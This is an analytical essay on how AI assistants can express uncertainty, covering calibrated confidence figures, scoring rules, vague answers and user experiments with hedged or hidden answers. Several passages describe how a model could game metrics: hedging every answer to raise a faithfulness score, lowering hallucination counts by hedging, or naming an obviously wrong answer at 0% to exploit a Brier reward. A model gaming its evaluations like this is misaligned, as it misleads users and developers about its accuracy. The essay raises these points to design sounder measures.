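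Badly calibrated advice can be worse than no advice. Suppose the adviser still says 40% in a fifth of cases and 2.5% in the rest, but the true risks are 14% and 9%. If the user whose protection costs 20 believes the stated risks, she spends an average of 4 on protection and loses an average of 7.2 from harm. Her expected loss is 11.2, compared with 10 without the advice. The expected loss of the user whose protection costs 5 increases by more, from 5 to 8.2, because he stops protecting when he hears 2.5%, although the true risk of 9% still justifies protection.

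If they knew the true risks behind the adviser's figures, they would go back to losing 10 and 5. This is why Richardson recommends relabelling unreliable forecasts before users see them. Smaller errors may do little damage. Murphy found that even moderately unreliable probabilities kept their advantage at most, if not all, cost–loss ratios. But a user who has no record of an assistant's past answers can't tell how far off its figures are.

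Users can also give a good figure too much weight. The user who obeys a 40% warning when his protection costs 50 loses 2 per case on average by making this mistake. Experiments are needed to find out how often people make it. If they usually treat a candidate answer as the answer, withholding it could help them, even though it would only hurt an ideal reasoner.

Repeating a question creates a similar risk. Suppose a user thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and asks three independent sources that are each right 70% of the time. If all three say it is true, her confidence should rise to about 93%. If she instead asks one of them three times and it always repeats its first reply, her confidence should stay at 70%. Language models often repeat their mistakes, as Ding found with GPT-4.1. Two websites that copied the same error may also look independent, but they should count as one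 source.

Finally, some acts can't be undone. Richardson notes that the basic cost–loss model assumes users care only about their average expense over many cases. A farmer whom one frost could bankrupt also has to consider the risk of losing his farm. He can still use the formula, but L has to include the farm as well as the crop.

### Is the lead worth testing?

Often a user doesn't have to choose between believing an answer and ignoring it, because she can check it. If a lead has probability *p* of being right, is worth G if it is, and costs K to test, it is worth testing when

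*p* × G > K

This assumes that the test gives a clear result and that a failed test costs nothing more.

Suppose a programmer's server keeps crashing, and an assistant suggests with 30% confidence that a timeout setting is to blame. Changing the setting and checking whether the crashes stop takes a minute, while she expects finding the fault without the suggestion to take an hour. The test therefore saves an average of 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes of searching. It is worth doing at any probability above 1/60, or about 1.7%, so an assistant that withheld every answer below 50% confidence would leave her worse off on average.

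If she has several leads, it is better to start with the one that has the highest probability per minute of testing, which may not be the most likely one. Suppose another possible cause has a 50% chance of being right but takes ten minutes to test, and only one of the two can be the cause. Testing the timeout first takes an expected 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8 minutes, while testing the other cause first takes an expected 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 10.5 minutes.

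The calculation changes if trying a wrong lead does damage. If the damage costs D, the lead is worth testing when

*p* × G > K + (1 − *p*) × D

If a wrong setting would corrupt data that takes an hour to restore, the programmer should expect to spend 1 + 0.7 × 60 = 43 minutes to save 18, so she shouldn't try it on the live server. If she can make a copy in five minutes and test the lead on that, she spends only six minutes, and the lead is once again worth testing.

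If a user can't check a 30% confident answer about a drug dose, the only way to test it is to give the drug, and a wrong dose may do permanent damage. If a wrong dose is nine times as bad as the right one is good, the formula for answering under penalties requires 90% confidence. At 30%, acting on the answer has an expected value of 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6, so the user should do what she would have done without it.

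Even if she rings a pharmacist, the 30% answer is worth very little, because the pharmacist can tell her the right dose about as quickly as he can confirm or reject hers. A low-confidence answer saves work only when checking it is easier than finding the right answer from scratch. This is true of many software faults, and of the film if no catalogue lists it by title but the director's own filmography does.

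Suppose a user has 100 questions about such films, and the assistant's best candidate has a 40% chance of being right on half of them and a 2% chance on the other half. Checking a name takes one minute, and finding a director is worth ten minutes of her time. What she gains overall depends on what the assistant shows her:

| The assistant gives | The user checks | Directors found | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
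| "I don't know" | None | 0 | 0 minutes |
| Names only | All 100 | 21 | 110 minutes |
| Names and confidence | The 50 at 40% | 20 | 150 minutes |

If she sees only the names, each has a 21% chance of being right as far as she can tell, so she checks them all. If she also sees the confidence figures, she can skip the weak candidates, which would take her 50 minutes to check and turn up one more director. In this example, most of the value comes from the names, but the confidence figures also help.

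### How to weigh a partial answer

A user who receives "Varga, about 40%" should first consider how far to trust the figure. If she has a record of the assistant's answers to similar questions, she can see how often its 40% answers were right. If not, she can ask whether her decision would change if the true figure were 20% or 60%. A one-minute check that could save ten minutes is worth making at either figure. If her decision would change, she should investigate the figure further before relying on it.

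The value of a name at 40% also depends on her alternatives. It is useful if she has no other lead, but not if she has the film's credits in front of her. She should also ask for the next most likely name. If that name is at 15% and she rules out Varga, its probability rises to 25%, since 15 is a quarter of the remaining 60. If it starts at 38%, it rises to about 63%, and she should plan to check both names from the start.

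If she can easily check the answer, she should do so before relying on it, since a good check will show whether it's right. If she can't check, her decision depends on how bad a mistake would be, so she can write "Varga" at the pub quiz but should leave it out of the festival programme.

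## Can an answer carry its doubt instead of being withheld?

"Varga, about 40%" gives a user a name and a reason to be careful with it. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) compares several other ways for an assistant to express doubt, using the question "What is the largest US city?" Suppose a model is 60% confident in Los Angeles, 25% in New York and 10% in Chicago, with the other 5% spread over the rest.

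| Form | Answer | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "60%: Los Angeles" | The best candidate and its probability | The other candidates |
| Verbal hedge | "Possibly Los Angeles" | The best candidate and a warning | The probability and the other candidates |
| Ranked list | "Los Angeles 60%, New York 25%, Chicago 10%" | Nearly everything | Brevity |
| Less specific answer | "A coastal city" | A claim that is at least 85% likely | The name of any city |

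The largest US city is New York by population and Sitka, Alaska, by area. Whichever measure is meant, "Los Angeles" is a wrong answer and "a coastal city" is a correct one.

If an answer lists the possible cities, a user who rules out Los Angeles can go straight to New York. But a biography with thirty doubtful facts would be unreadable with a list for each. A hedge like "possibly" fits easily into such a text, though readers may disagree widely about what it means.

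None of these answers explains why the model is unsure. Yona and colleagues point out that a single confidence figure doesn't show whether the model has forgotten a fact or the question is unclear. Here, asking "Do you mean by population or by area?" might help more than any of the four.

The forms can also be combined. "A coastal city, most likely Los Angeles (60%)" is only a few words longer than the number alone.

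### The case for an honest number

One of the exam schemes gives *c* − *t* points for an answer and 0 for silence, where *t* is the confidence threshold and *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A developer who knew *t* would only have to decide whether the assistant should answer. But an assistant has many users, and it usually doesn't know their thresholds.

Suppose it reports a probability *p* with its answer, and each user relies on the answer if *p* is above her own threshold. If users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, those with thresholds below *p* each get *c* − *t*, and the rest get 0. The average over all users is

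∫₀ᵖ (*c* − *t*) d*t* = *pc* − *p*²/2

This is the Brier score in another form. Since *c* is either 0 or 1, *c*² equals *c*, and so

*pc* − *p*²/2 = *c*/2 − (*c* − *p*)²/2

The term *c*/2 doesn't depend on *p*, so for a given answer, the report with the lowest expected squared error has the highest expected payoff. If the answer has probability *q* of being right, the expected payoff is *qp* − *p*²/2. This reaches its maximum of *q*²/2 when *p* equals *q*.

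The table compares an honest number with a plain answer, which users are assumed to take as certain, and with silence.

| Chance of being right | Plain answer | "I don't know" | Honest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.40 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 40% | −0.10 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.405 |

Stating a confidence level with an answer helps most when confidence is near 50%. At 90% it adds almost nothing to a plain answer, and at 10% the answer is hardly more useful than no answer, even with the number attached. A developer who doesn't want figures in every reply could include them only when confidence is in the middle of the range.

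Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) trace the result for evenly spread thresholds to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966, in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They equate the average loss with the whole Brier score, but it is half that score, as *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) states. Schervish (1989) showed the general result in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, which is that every proper scoring rule amounts to an average over yes-or-no decisions with different thresholds. A scoring rule is proper if people expect to score best by reporting their actual confidence.

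In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) weights each threshold according to how likely one is to face a decision with that threshold and how much would be at stake. Equal weights give the Brier score. Weights of 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which are largest near 0 and 1, give the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors much more severely. Someone deciding whether to insure a house against fire should put a lot of weight on low thresholds, because a risk of 1% is very different from one of 0.01%. Someone deciding whether to cancel a picnic should put most of the weight near 50%.

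An honest report is at least as good for users as a false one, however their thresholds are spread. It leads each user to rely on the answer exactly when its probability is above her threshold. If the assistant reports 60% when it is 40% confident, the only users who change their decision are those with thresholds between 40% and 60%, and each of them is worse off on average.

The mixture does affect how useful the number is. If every user needs at least 90% confidence and can't check the answer, "Varga, 40%" is no more useful than no answer. Flores and colleagues discuss a similar objection by Assel and others, that the Brier score averages over thresholds no clinician would consider plausible. Their solution is to average only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%. A developer who knows roughly what users need could do the same.

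### How long should a list be?

A ranked list needs a rule for where to stop. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, propose one without a confidence threshold. They train several versions of a model on the same data in different ways and record the lowest and highest probability that any version gives each candidate. The system gives a single answer if its lowest probability is above every rival's highest. Otherwise it lists every candidate that this test doesn't rule out.

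On multiple-choice questions, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave a single answer 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. Their lists of possible answers were short, averaging 1.1 to 1.5 options when single answers are counted as lists of one. When the researchers corrupted the text that the questions were about, the share of single answers fell from 87% to 92% down to 65% to 71%.

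The rule measures whether the versions agree, not whether the answer is likely to be right. If every version gave Varga between 35% and 45% and no other name more than 17%, the system would choose Varga, though he is probably the wrong man. It would still need to show the 35% alongside his name.

### Saying less until it is safe

People often deal with doubt by being less precise. Someone who can't remember whether a film came out in 1992 or 1993 says "the early nineties". Dorst and Mandelkern's formula for guesses describes this trade-off between being right and being informative. Jiang and colleagues built a system that makes the trade-off automatically.

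Their system asks a model the same question 100 times and groups the replies by meaning. It begins with the most common answer and adds similar ones until the set covers a chosen share of the replies. A second model then writes a claim that fits the answers in the set but not the others. To choose the share, the researchers use questions with known answers and find how vague the claims must be to reach a target accuracy. The accuracy guarantee applies to the average over similar questions, so any one claim can still be false.

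If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the system adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often than 2019. Holguín would call the resulting guess irrational, because it skips a more probable answer. But "2019 or 2020" is easier to put into words than "2016 or 2020", because it can be stated as "around 2020". Vague claims have to be describable as well as probable, which limits how well they can represent a model's uncertainty.

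Making an answer vaguer can make it true but less useful. When asked where the Yiddish singer Pepi Litman was born, the model first answered Kyiv, which was wrong. The vaguer answer "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong. The claim became true only when the system dropped "central or eastern", and by then it would hardly have helped anyone trying to find the town.

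A small Llama model beat GPT-4o's 38.2% accuracy on SimpleQA when its answers were vague enough. However, the marking accepted any relevant claim consistent with the true answer, and GPT-4o was naming specific people and places. A separate measure showed that the small model's claims became steadily less informative as they became more accurate. Asking a model to be vaguer worked less well, because its claims soon contained almost no information.

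A vague claim is most useful when it keeps the distinction the user cares about. If nearly all the likely directors of the obscure film are Hungarian, a festival programme can safely print "by a Hungarian director". At the pub quiz, that answer scores nothing, while guessing "Varga" has a 40% chance of scoring a point.

### Should the words match the model's own confidence?

Yona and colleagues want models to keep their specific answers and word each one so that the confidence it conveys matches the model's internal confidence in it. They call this faithful uncertainty.

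Internal confidence is measured as the share of the model's repeated replies that don't contradict its answer. Conveyed confidence is how likely a reader would think the answer is to be correct, judging only by its wording. Another language model stands in for the reader. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the gap between the two. If 40% of the replies are consistent with Varga being the director, a plain "Varga directed it" scores about 0.4, while "I'm about 40% sure it was Varga" scores about 1.

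This aim is easier to achieve than accuracy because a model only has to detect and express its confidence in its answer, whether or not the answer is true. Yona and colleagues compare this to trusting a doctor, who isn't expected to know everything but should distinguish a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis she is still testing.

Hedging every answer would be an obvious way to cheat, and users couldn't tell the model's good answers from its bad ones. Yona and colleagues therefore require the hedging in each answer to match the model's confidence in it, but their summary measure doesn't fully enforce this. It averages faithfulness evenly over all levels of confidence, and they say that a score of 0.5 means a model's words are unrelated to its confidence. That is true of a model that always sounds certain, but one that attached "50%" to every answer would be off by an average of 0.25 and so score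 0.75, higher than the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of leading models. One should therefore also check whether a model's hedges get stronger as its confidence falls.

A model that is consistently wrong is a harder problem, because its internal confidence is high and faithful wording would make it sound certain. Yona and colleagues accept this, calling such errors "honest mistakes" and saying that only more knowledge can fix them.

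That is fair, but it weakens their claim that users can act on faithful wording whether or not the model is right. For the science answers that GPT-4.1 kept repeating in Ding's data, faithful wording would convey at least 80% confidence, while calibrated wording would convey only 52%, which is the better figure for the user to have.

### Does redefining hallucination fix anything?

Yona and colleagues also propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 250 wrong. If it suitably hedges 200 of the wrong answers, its hallucination rate falls from 25% to 5%, though all 250 are still wrong. In their simulation, a model that abstained had to discard 52% of its correct answers to reach the same 5%, but under the new definition a model can get there without discarding any.

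They argue in defence that a hedged error, unlike a confident one, is a hypothesis the user can check. They also say that faithful uncertainty should complement efforts to make models more knowledgeable, not replace them. Both points are reasonable. A wrong name marked as doubtful does less harm than the same name stated as fact, at least if readers notice the hedge.

But the lower count is meaningful only if the model hedges its wrong answers more often than its right ones. If it also hedged 600 of its 750 correct answers, it would have hedged 80% of each group, and the hedges would not help readers tell the two apart, yet the hallucination rate would still be 5%. Developers who adopt the new definition should therefore also report the total number of wrong answers and the share of correct answers that were hedged.

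### How well do models' words match their confidence?

If a model uses "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, its users could still learn what it means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency across 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences where it used that hedge, again measuring confidence by repeated sampling. They then tested how well this average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences.

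For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets, so its hedges stood for different levels of confidence in different subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but partly because its hedges all stood for nearly the same confidence. It also ranked its hedges the least consistently of the 13 models.

Most models ranked their hedges in much the same order across datasets when Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the options. When they left it out, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it didn't fall for one small Qwen model. With most of these models, a user can learn something from whether a sentence has a hedge, but not much from which hedge it is.

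Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, have more room to express doubt. Yona and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which such models were better at expressing their confidence. But in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of each reasoning step with three measures of internal confidence, and found that training in reasoning didn't by itself improve the match. Prompts that had helped ordinary models mostly failed to help reasoning models.

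The three measures often gave different results for the same text. The table shows the averages for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on olympiad mathematics (AIME) and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

| | AIME | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 87% | 11% |
| Confidence conveyed by the words | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Confidence from hidden states and word probabilities | 0.89 | 0.82 |
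| Confidence from word probabilities alone | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Confidence from repeated sampling | 0.79 | 0.70 |

On the hard exam, QwQ's words conveyed less confidence on average than any of the three measures of its internal confidence indicated. Matching its words to its internal confidence would have made it sound surer about questions it usually got wrong. These figures are averages over reasoning steps, and a correct step can still lead to a wrong answer, so they don't prove that its final answers would have become more misleading. But they show that making a model's wording match its internal confidence can also make that wording a worse guide to whether the model is right.

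### Rewarding an honest figure

Training a model to express doubt is difficult because the right amount of doubt depends on what the model knows. Yona and colleagues explain that a fixed set of examples soon goes out of date. An example that trains the model to say "I'm not sure" about a fact it knows teaches it to express doubt it doesn't have. The researchers also cite growing evidence that models' confidence is fairly well calibrated after the first stage of training, and that later training for helpfulness and safety tends to make models overconfident.

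A reward avoids the problem of outdated examples, because it scores whatever answer and probability the model gives at the time. The formula for users with unknown thresholds could serve as the reward. If a model names a director and states a probability *p*, it gets *pc* − *p*²/2, where *c* is 1 if the name is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right.

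If the reward were based only on the Brier score, a model could get a perfect score by naming someone who obviously didn't direct the film and stating 0% confidence. The term *c*/2 closes this loophole. It changes which answer is best without changing the best confidence to state for a given answer. With it, the wrong name at 0% earns 0, the same as silence, and an honest "Varga, 40%" earns 0.08 on average.

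There is still little evidence from such training. The model that Wu, Liu and colleagues trained did better when a threshold was applied to its confidence than when the threshold was given in the prompt. This suggests that it is easier to train a model to give a useful confidence figure than to act on someone else's threshold. That would suit users who want to apply their own thresholds.

Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. Its stated confidence could still be well calibrated overall, because models do make more mistakes about rare things. But it might say "40%" about every obscure film, whether it had a strong candidate for the director or none. To detect this, a developer could test the model on equally obscure films and check whether it states higher confidence when it names the right director.

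## What do people do with hedged, hidden and withheld answers?

An ideal user can expect to do at least as well with "Varga, about 40%" as with "I don't know". Real users may do worse, because they might treat the name as certain or overlook the 40%. Researchers study this by measuring how much people trust a system, how often they agree with its answers, and how often their own final answers are right. Higher trust and agreement don't always come with more correct answers, since an assistant that sounded sure of everything could score well on both while leading people into more mistakes.

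### What people read into an ordinary answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that answers from three language models were right. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, but not the model's confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, while GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

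In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations as the models normally write them. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly thought the models were more accurate than they were. They were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence did this fairly well:

| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
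| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were not detectably better at this than the rest.

The other 179 people saw explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Some explanations were long, some were short, and some gave only the answer and the opening phrase. People's estimates fell with each step down in expressed confidence.

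People were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. But the long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favoured no difference.

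*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports a similar effect on agreement in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent, so they notice some of what an explanation contains.

Steyvers and colleagues also asked what would happen if a model's hedges matched its confidence. They reanalyzed their second experiment, keeping only the cases where the wording happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiment.

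Nobody in the experiment used an assistant whose hedges were consistently reliable. People who used one might learn to pay more attention to hedges, or they might stop noticing them after a few weeks.

Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own final answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the hedges to the model's confidence made no difference to how often people's final answers were right.

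The task explains much of this. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so if they learned that answer A was doubtful, they still had to choose between B, C and D, and they couldn't leave the question blank. If wrong answers had lost points and blanks had not, they might have used the hedges to decide which questions to skip.

### How far does a hedge move people?

The exact words can matter a lot. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when different phrases introduced it:

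| Phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages listed for the phrases are all multiples of four, which is consistent with 25 people judging each one. If so, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for that. Steyvers and colleagues point out that this was a simulated trivia task without real model answers. Still, the results suggest that "I'm not sure, maybe it's Varga" could have almost the same effect as withholding the name, since hardly anyone would rely on it.

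In a 2024 experiment, Kim and colleagues tested hedges on 404 people who could look things up. Later studies adapted measures from it, including *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) and *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026). Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw AI answers based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot, four of them right and four wrong. One of these groups saw only plain answers, another saw half the answers hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), and the third saw half hedged impersonally ("It's unclear, but it seems..."). A fourth group saw no AI answers.

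The table shows how often people agreed with right and wrong answers. For the group without AI, it shows how often their own answers happened to match.

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
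| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

A first-person hedge lowered agreement with wrong answers by about 8 percentage points and with right answers by 3. The impersonal hedge lowered agreement by 15 and 12 points, respectively. The analysis was exploratory, so the exact sizes are uncertain. People who saw first-person hedges also seem to have been warier of answers without a hedge, perhaps because they had learned that the system could be unsure.

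People's final answers were right 63.9% of the time with an AI that never hedged, 67.9% with impersonal hedges and 72.8% with first-person hedges. The improvement with impersonal hedges wasn't statistically significant. First-person hedges made people less keen to use the system, lowering that rating from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, so a company that chose its wording by that rating would have dropped the hedges that helped people most. Ratings of how trustworthy the system was hardly changed.

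The hedges didn't indicate which answers were right, because the researchers added them to right and wrong answers alike. They probably helped by making people check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, people had to decide without outside sources, and their final answers didn't improve even though the hedges did carry information about which answers were right. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but the results are consistent with the idea that hedges help most when people can check the answers.

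### Does hiding false content help?

Do and Geyer tested what happens when a system hides doubtful content instead of marking it. They used biographies of little-known people written by ChatGPT, with an average of 34 claims each, 43% of them false. The participants were 148 employees of IBM, where both researchers work. Each person imagined being a journalist, read four biographies and judged whether one statement about each subject was correct. They could follow a link to the subject's Wikipedia page to check.

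One group saw the original biographies, another saw them with the less factual parts highlighted in orange, and a third saw them with the reliable parts highlighted in blue. For the fourth group, the researchers replaced the less factual parts with a mark, as in "He studied architecture [..]". For the fifth, they made those parts less specific, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s".

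| Treatment | Trust in the system (1–5) | Perceived correctness (1–5) | Statements judged correctly | Opened the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 3.15 | 78% | 58% |
| Doubtful parts marked | 3.23 | 2.78 | 66% | 37% |
| Reliable parts marked | 3.31 | 3.17 | 78% | 60% |
| Doubtful parts removed | 3.87 | 3.77 | 86% | 59% |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 3.87 | 3.78 | 90% | 56% |

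People trusted the system significantly more when it removed doubtful parts or made them vague than in any other condition. They also rated those texts as more correct. Ratings of completeness didn't differ significantly, although the texts with parts removed had the lowest average, 3.07 compared with 3.45 for the original. Readers had almost never heard of the people in the biographies, so it would have been hard for them to notice that something important was missing.

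It is less clear that hiding content improved decisions. People judged significantly more statements correctly when the doubtful parts were removed or made vague than when they were marked, but not significantly more than with the original text. Each group had only about 30 people, so the gains of 8 and 12 percentage points over the original text could reflect a real benefit or chance.

The extra trust was deserved, because the edits removed all the false claims and nothing else. They could do this only because human annotators had already checked every claim, and the "less factual" parts were the false ones. A real assistant would have to use its confidence, which separates true claims from false ones much less reliably. Most of the answers withheld in the simulation by Yona and colleagues were correct. Do and Geyer acknowledge that real factuality estimates could cause a system to hide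 valuable information.

Perfect labels also made the judging task easier. People who saw a biography with the false parts removed could be right every time by accepting statements that were still in the text and rejecting the rest. With a real assistant, the same habit would make them reject every true claim the assistant had withheld.

Marking the doubtful parts in orange gave people the same information, so someone who rejected every marked claim and accepted the rest should have made hardly any mistakes. But people in this group were right only 66% of the time. Fewer of them opened the link, though that difference wasn't significant. They may have taken the marks as a reason to be careful but then not checked.

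The orange marks also expressed too little doubt. They meant "this is less factual", but everything in orange was false, so an accurate label would have been "this is wrong". The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how people would treat "Varga, about 40%", where the name may well be right and the number is the probability that it is.

Do and Geyer suggest a compromise in which the system hides doubtful text but shows it when readers move the mouse over the gap. A festival programme editor would then have a clean text, and a film researcher could still see the possible name. They also say their findings don't apply to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight.

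### When the machine passes the question back

When an AI system abstains, it sometimes hands the question to a person. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied what that person does next. Their 198 participants decided whether each of a set of photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. This is often hard because many animals are far away or camouflaged and many photographs are empty.

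Every participant judged 80 photographs that an AI system had been too unsure to classify. Some came with a notice that the system had deferred, some with its prediction, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people were right. The figures in the last column are approximate and derived from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
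|---|---|---|
| No notice | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Notice that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they knew that the system had deferred to them but didn't see its answer. Bondi and colleagues think that knowing about the deferral led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. If the explanation is right, saying "I don't know" is more useful than passing the question on without comment.

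Showing the prediction without the notice lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on photographs that the system got wrong, and raised it by only 5.1 points on those it got right. This happened because people and the system tended to find the same photographs difficult. Before seeing the prediction, people agreed with the system about 70% of the time when it was right, which left less room to improve, but only 45% of the time when it was wrong, so the prediction could mislead more of them. People were also more likely to follow the prediction when they were unsure themselves.

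These figures allow a rough estimate of how good a prediction had to be before showing it helped. If the system is right with probability *a*, showing the prediction changes people's accuracy by

5.1 × *a* − 8.7 × (1 − *a*)

percentage points, which is positive when *a* is above about 0.63. Bondi and colleagues had chosen the photographs so that the system was right on exactly half. On all the photographs it deferred, it was right 57.7% of the time, still below the estimated break-even point. This assumes that the gains and losses stay the same as the system's accuracy changes, which they might not.

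The harm also depended on how the system presented its prediction. On photographs that the system got wrong, people who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time. In the other three conditions, including the one that combined the prediction with the notice, accuracy averaged 50.6%, about chance. So the notice seems to have kept wrong predictions from misleading people, though they still did better overall without seeing one.

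### Is the answer at fault, or the way it is expressed?

One could conclude from these experiments that people can't use uncertain answers properly and developers should therefore withhold them, or that people misuse them because systems express the uncertainty badly.

Bondi and colleagues' results are the best evidence for withholding, since people did better without the prediction even when they knew the system was unsure. Kim and colleagues' results also seem to favour it. People with no AI were right 74.2% of the time, slightly more often than those who saw first-person hedges and much more often than those who saw only plain answers.

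However, the AI in both experiments was right exactly half the time on questions with two possible answers, so its answers were no better than a coin toss and couldn't help even an ideal user. A 40% chance for Varga is informative, because a name picked at random from all the world's film directors would almost never be right.

Comparing people's results with the AI's own accuracy makes this clearer:

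| Experiment | AI's accuracy | People without its answers | People with its plain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 50% | 74% | 64% |
| Bondi and colleagues | 50% | 58% | about 56% |
| Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 52% | about 35% | 51% |

The last row is less certain than the others because the 35% comes from an earlier study, cited by Steyvers and colleagues, in which people without special knowledge answered similar questions, and the 51% includes people who saw hedged answers. But the pattern is plausible. People's accuracy moved towards the AI's, so its answers hurt those who could do better alone and helped the rest. An assistant that withheld every answer below 75% confidence would have protected many people in the first two experiments from bad advice, but left many in the third to guess.

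Developers usually don't know whether a user has a better source, but the user often does, which is a reason to express doubt. There is fairly good evidence that people respond to doubt. Steyvers and colleagues' participants lowered their estimates when a model sounded unsure, and first-person hedges reduced agreement with wrong medical answers more than with right ones. In the camera experiment, the notice seems to have undone the damage from wrong predictions.

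Do and Geyer found that people did worse when the system marked false claims than when it removed them, which supports hiding such claims. But the system marked them with an orange highlight, which is a crude way to express doubt and was far too weak for claims that were certainly false. A system should leave out or correct a claim known to be false, but it is much harder to decide what to do with a claim that has a 40% chance of being true.

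Together, the experiments suggest showing a hedged answer when it is clearly better than what the user could come up with alone, or when the user can check it. They suggest withholding answers whose accuracy is close to chance, particularly when the user must decide at once and cannot check them. In the many cases between these, the best choice probably depends on how well the assistant expresses its doubt.

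### What short quizzes leave out

These experiments used phrases, colours and notices rather than numbers, so none of them compared "Varga, about 40%" with "Varga" and "I don't know". Bondi and colleagues present deferral as a practical alternative to probabilities, which people often find hard to understand. That may be true, but a percentage could still work better than a vague phrase such as "I'm not sure".

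A direct test would give people questions about obscure films and randomly vary which of the three replies they see. They could search for the answer, which would take time, or leave the question blank. Researchers could count correct answers, errors and minutes spent. The replies would need to be based on a current model's real confidence, so that withholding an answer would sometimes mean losing a correct one.

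The existing results are harder to apply because participants have little at stake. They lose nothing by accepting a wrong medical answer, so they probably check less carefully than a patient who might lose a great deal. Do and Geyer asked people to imagine damage to their professional reputation, but this is unlikely to have the same effect as a real risk. On the other hand, participants who know that researchers are watching may check more often than someone who is tired and wants to finish work.

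Checking is also difficult to measure. Do and Geyer counted clicks on the Wikipedia link. Kim and colleagues also tracked clicks, but had to ask people whether they had done their own searches. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* logs both the links people follow and their own internet searches, so researchers can see whether a hedge changes what people do as well as what they report.

Most of the models were also old, and the researchers deliberately chose questions the models often got wrong. People who use a much more accurate assistant every day may come to accept its answers without thinking. A rare hedge might then stand out more, or they might equally miss it because they have stopped reading closely. A single session of eight or forty questions can't show which is more likely.

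Records of real conversations avoid some of these problems but create others. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that these records show what users say next but reveal little about what users believe or later decide. If someone asks about the film, reads "possibly Varga" and closes the window, the log doesn't show whether they looked him up, printed his name in the programme or gave up. Real answers also mix hedges with explanations and citations, and citations can increase trust even when they give an answer little support. A user might overlook "possibly" because the sentence ends with a link.
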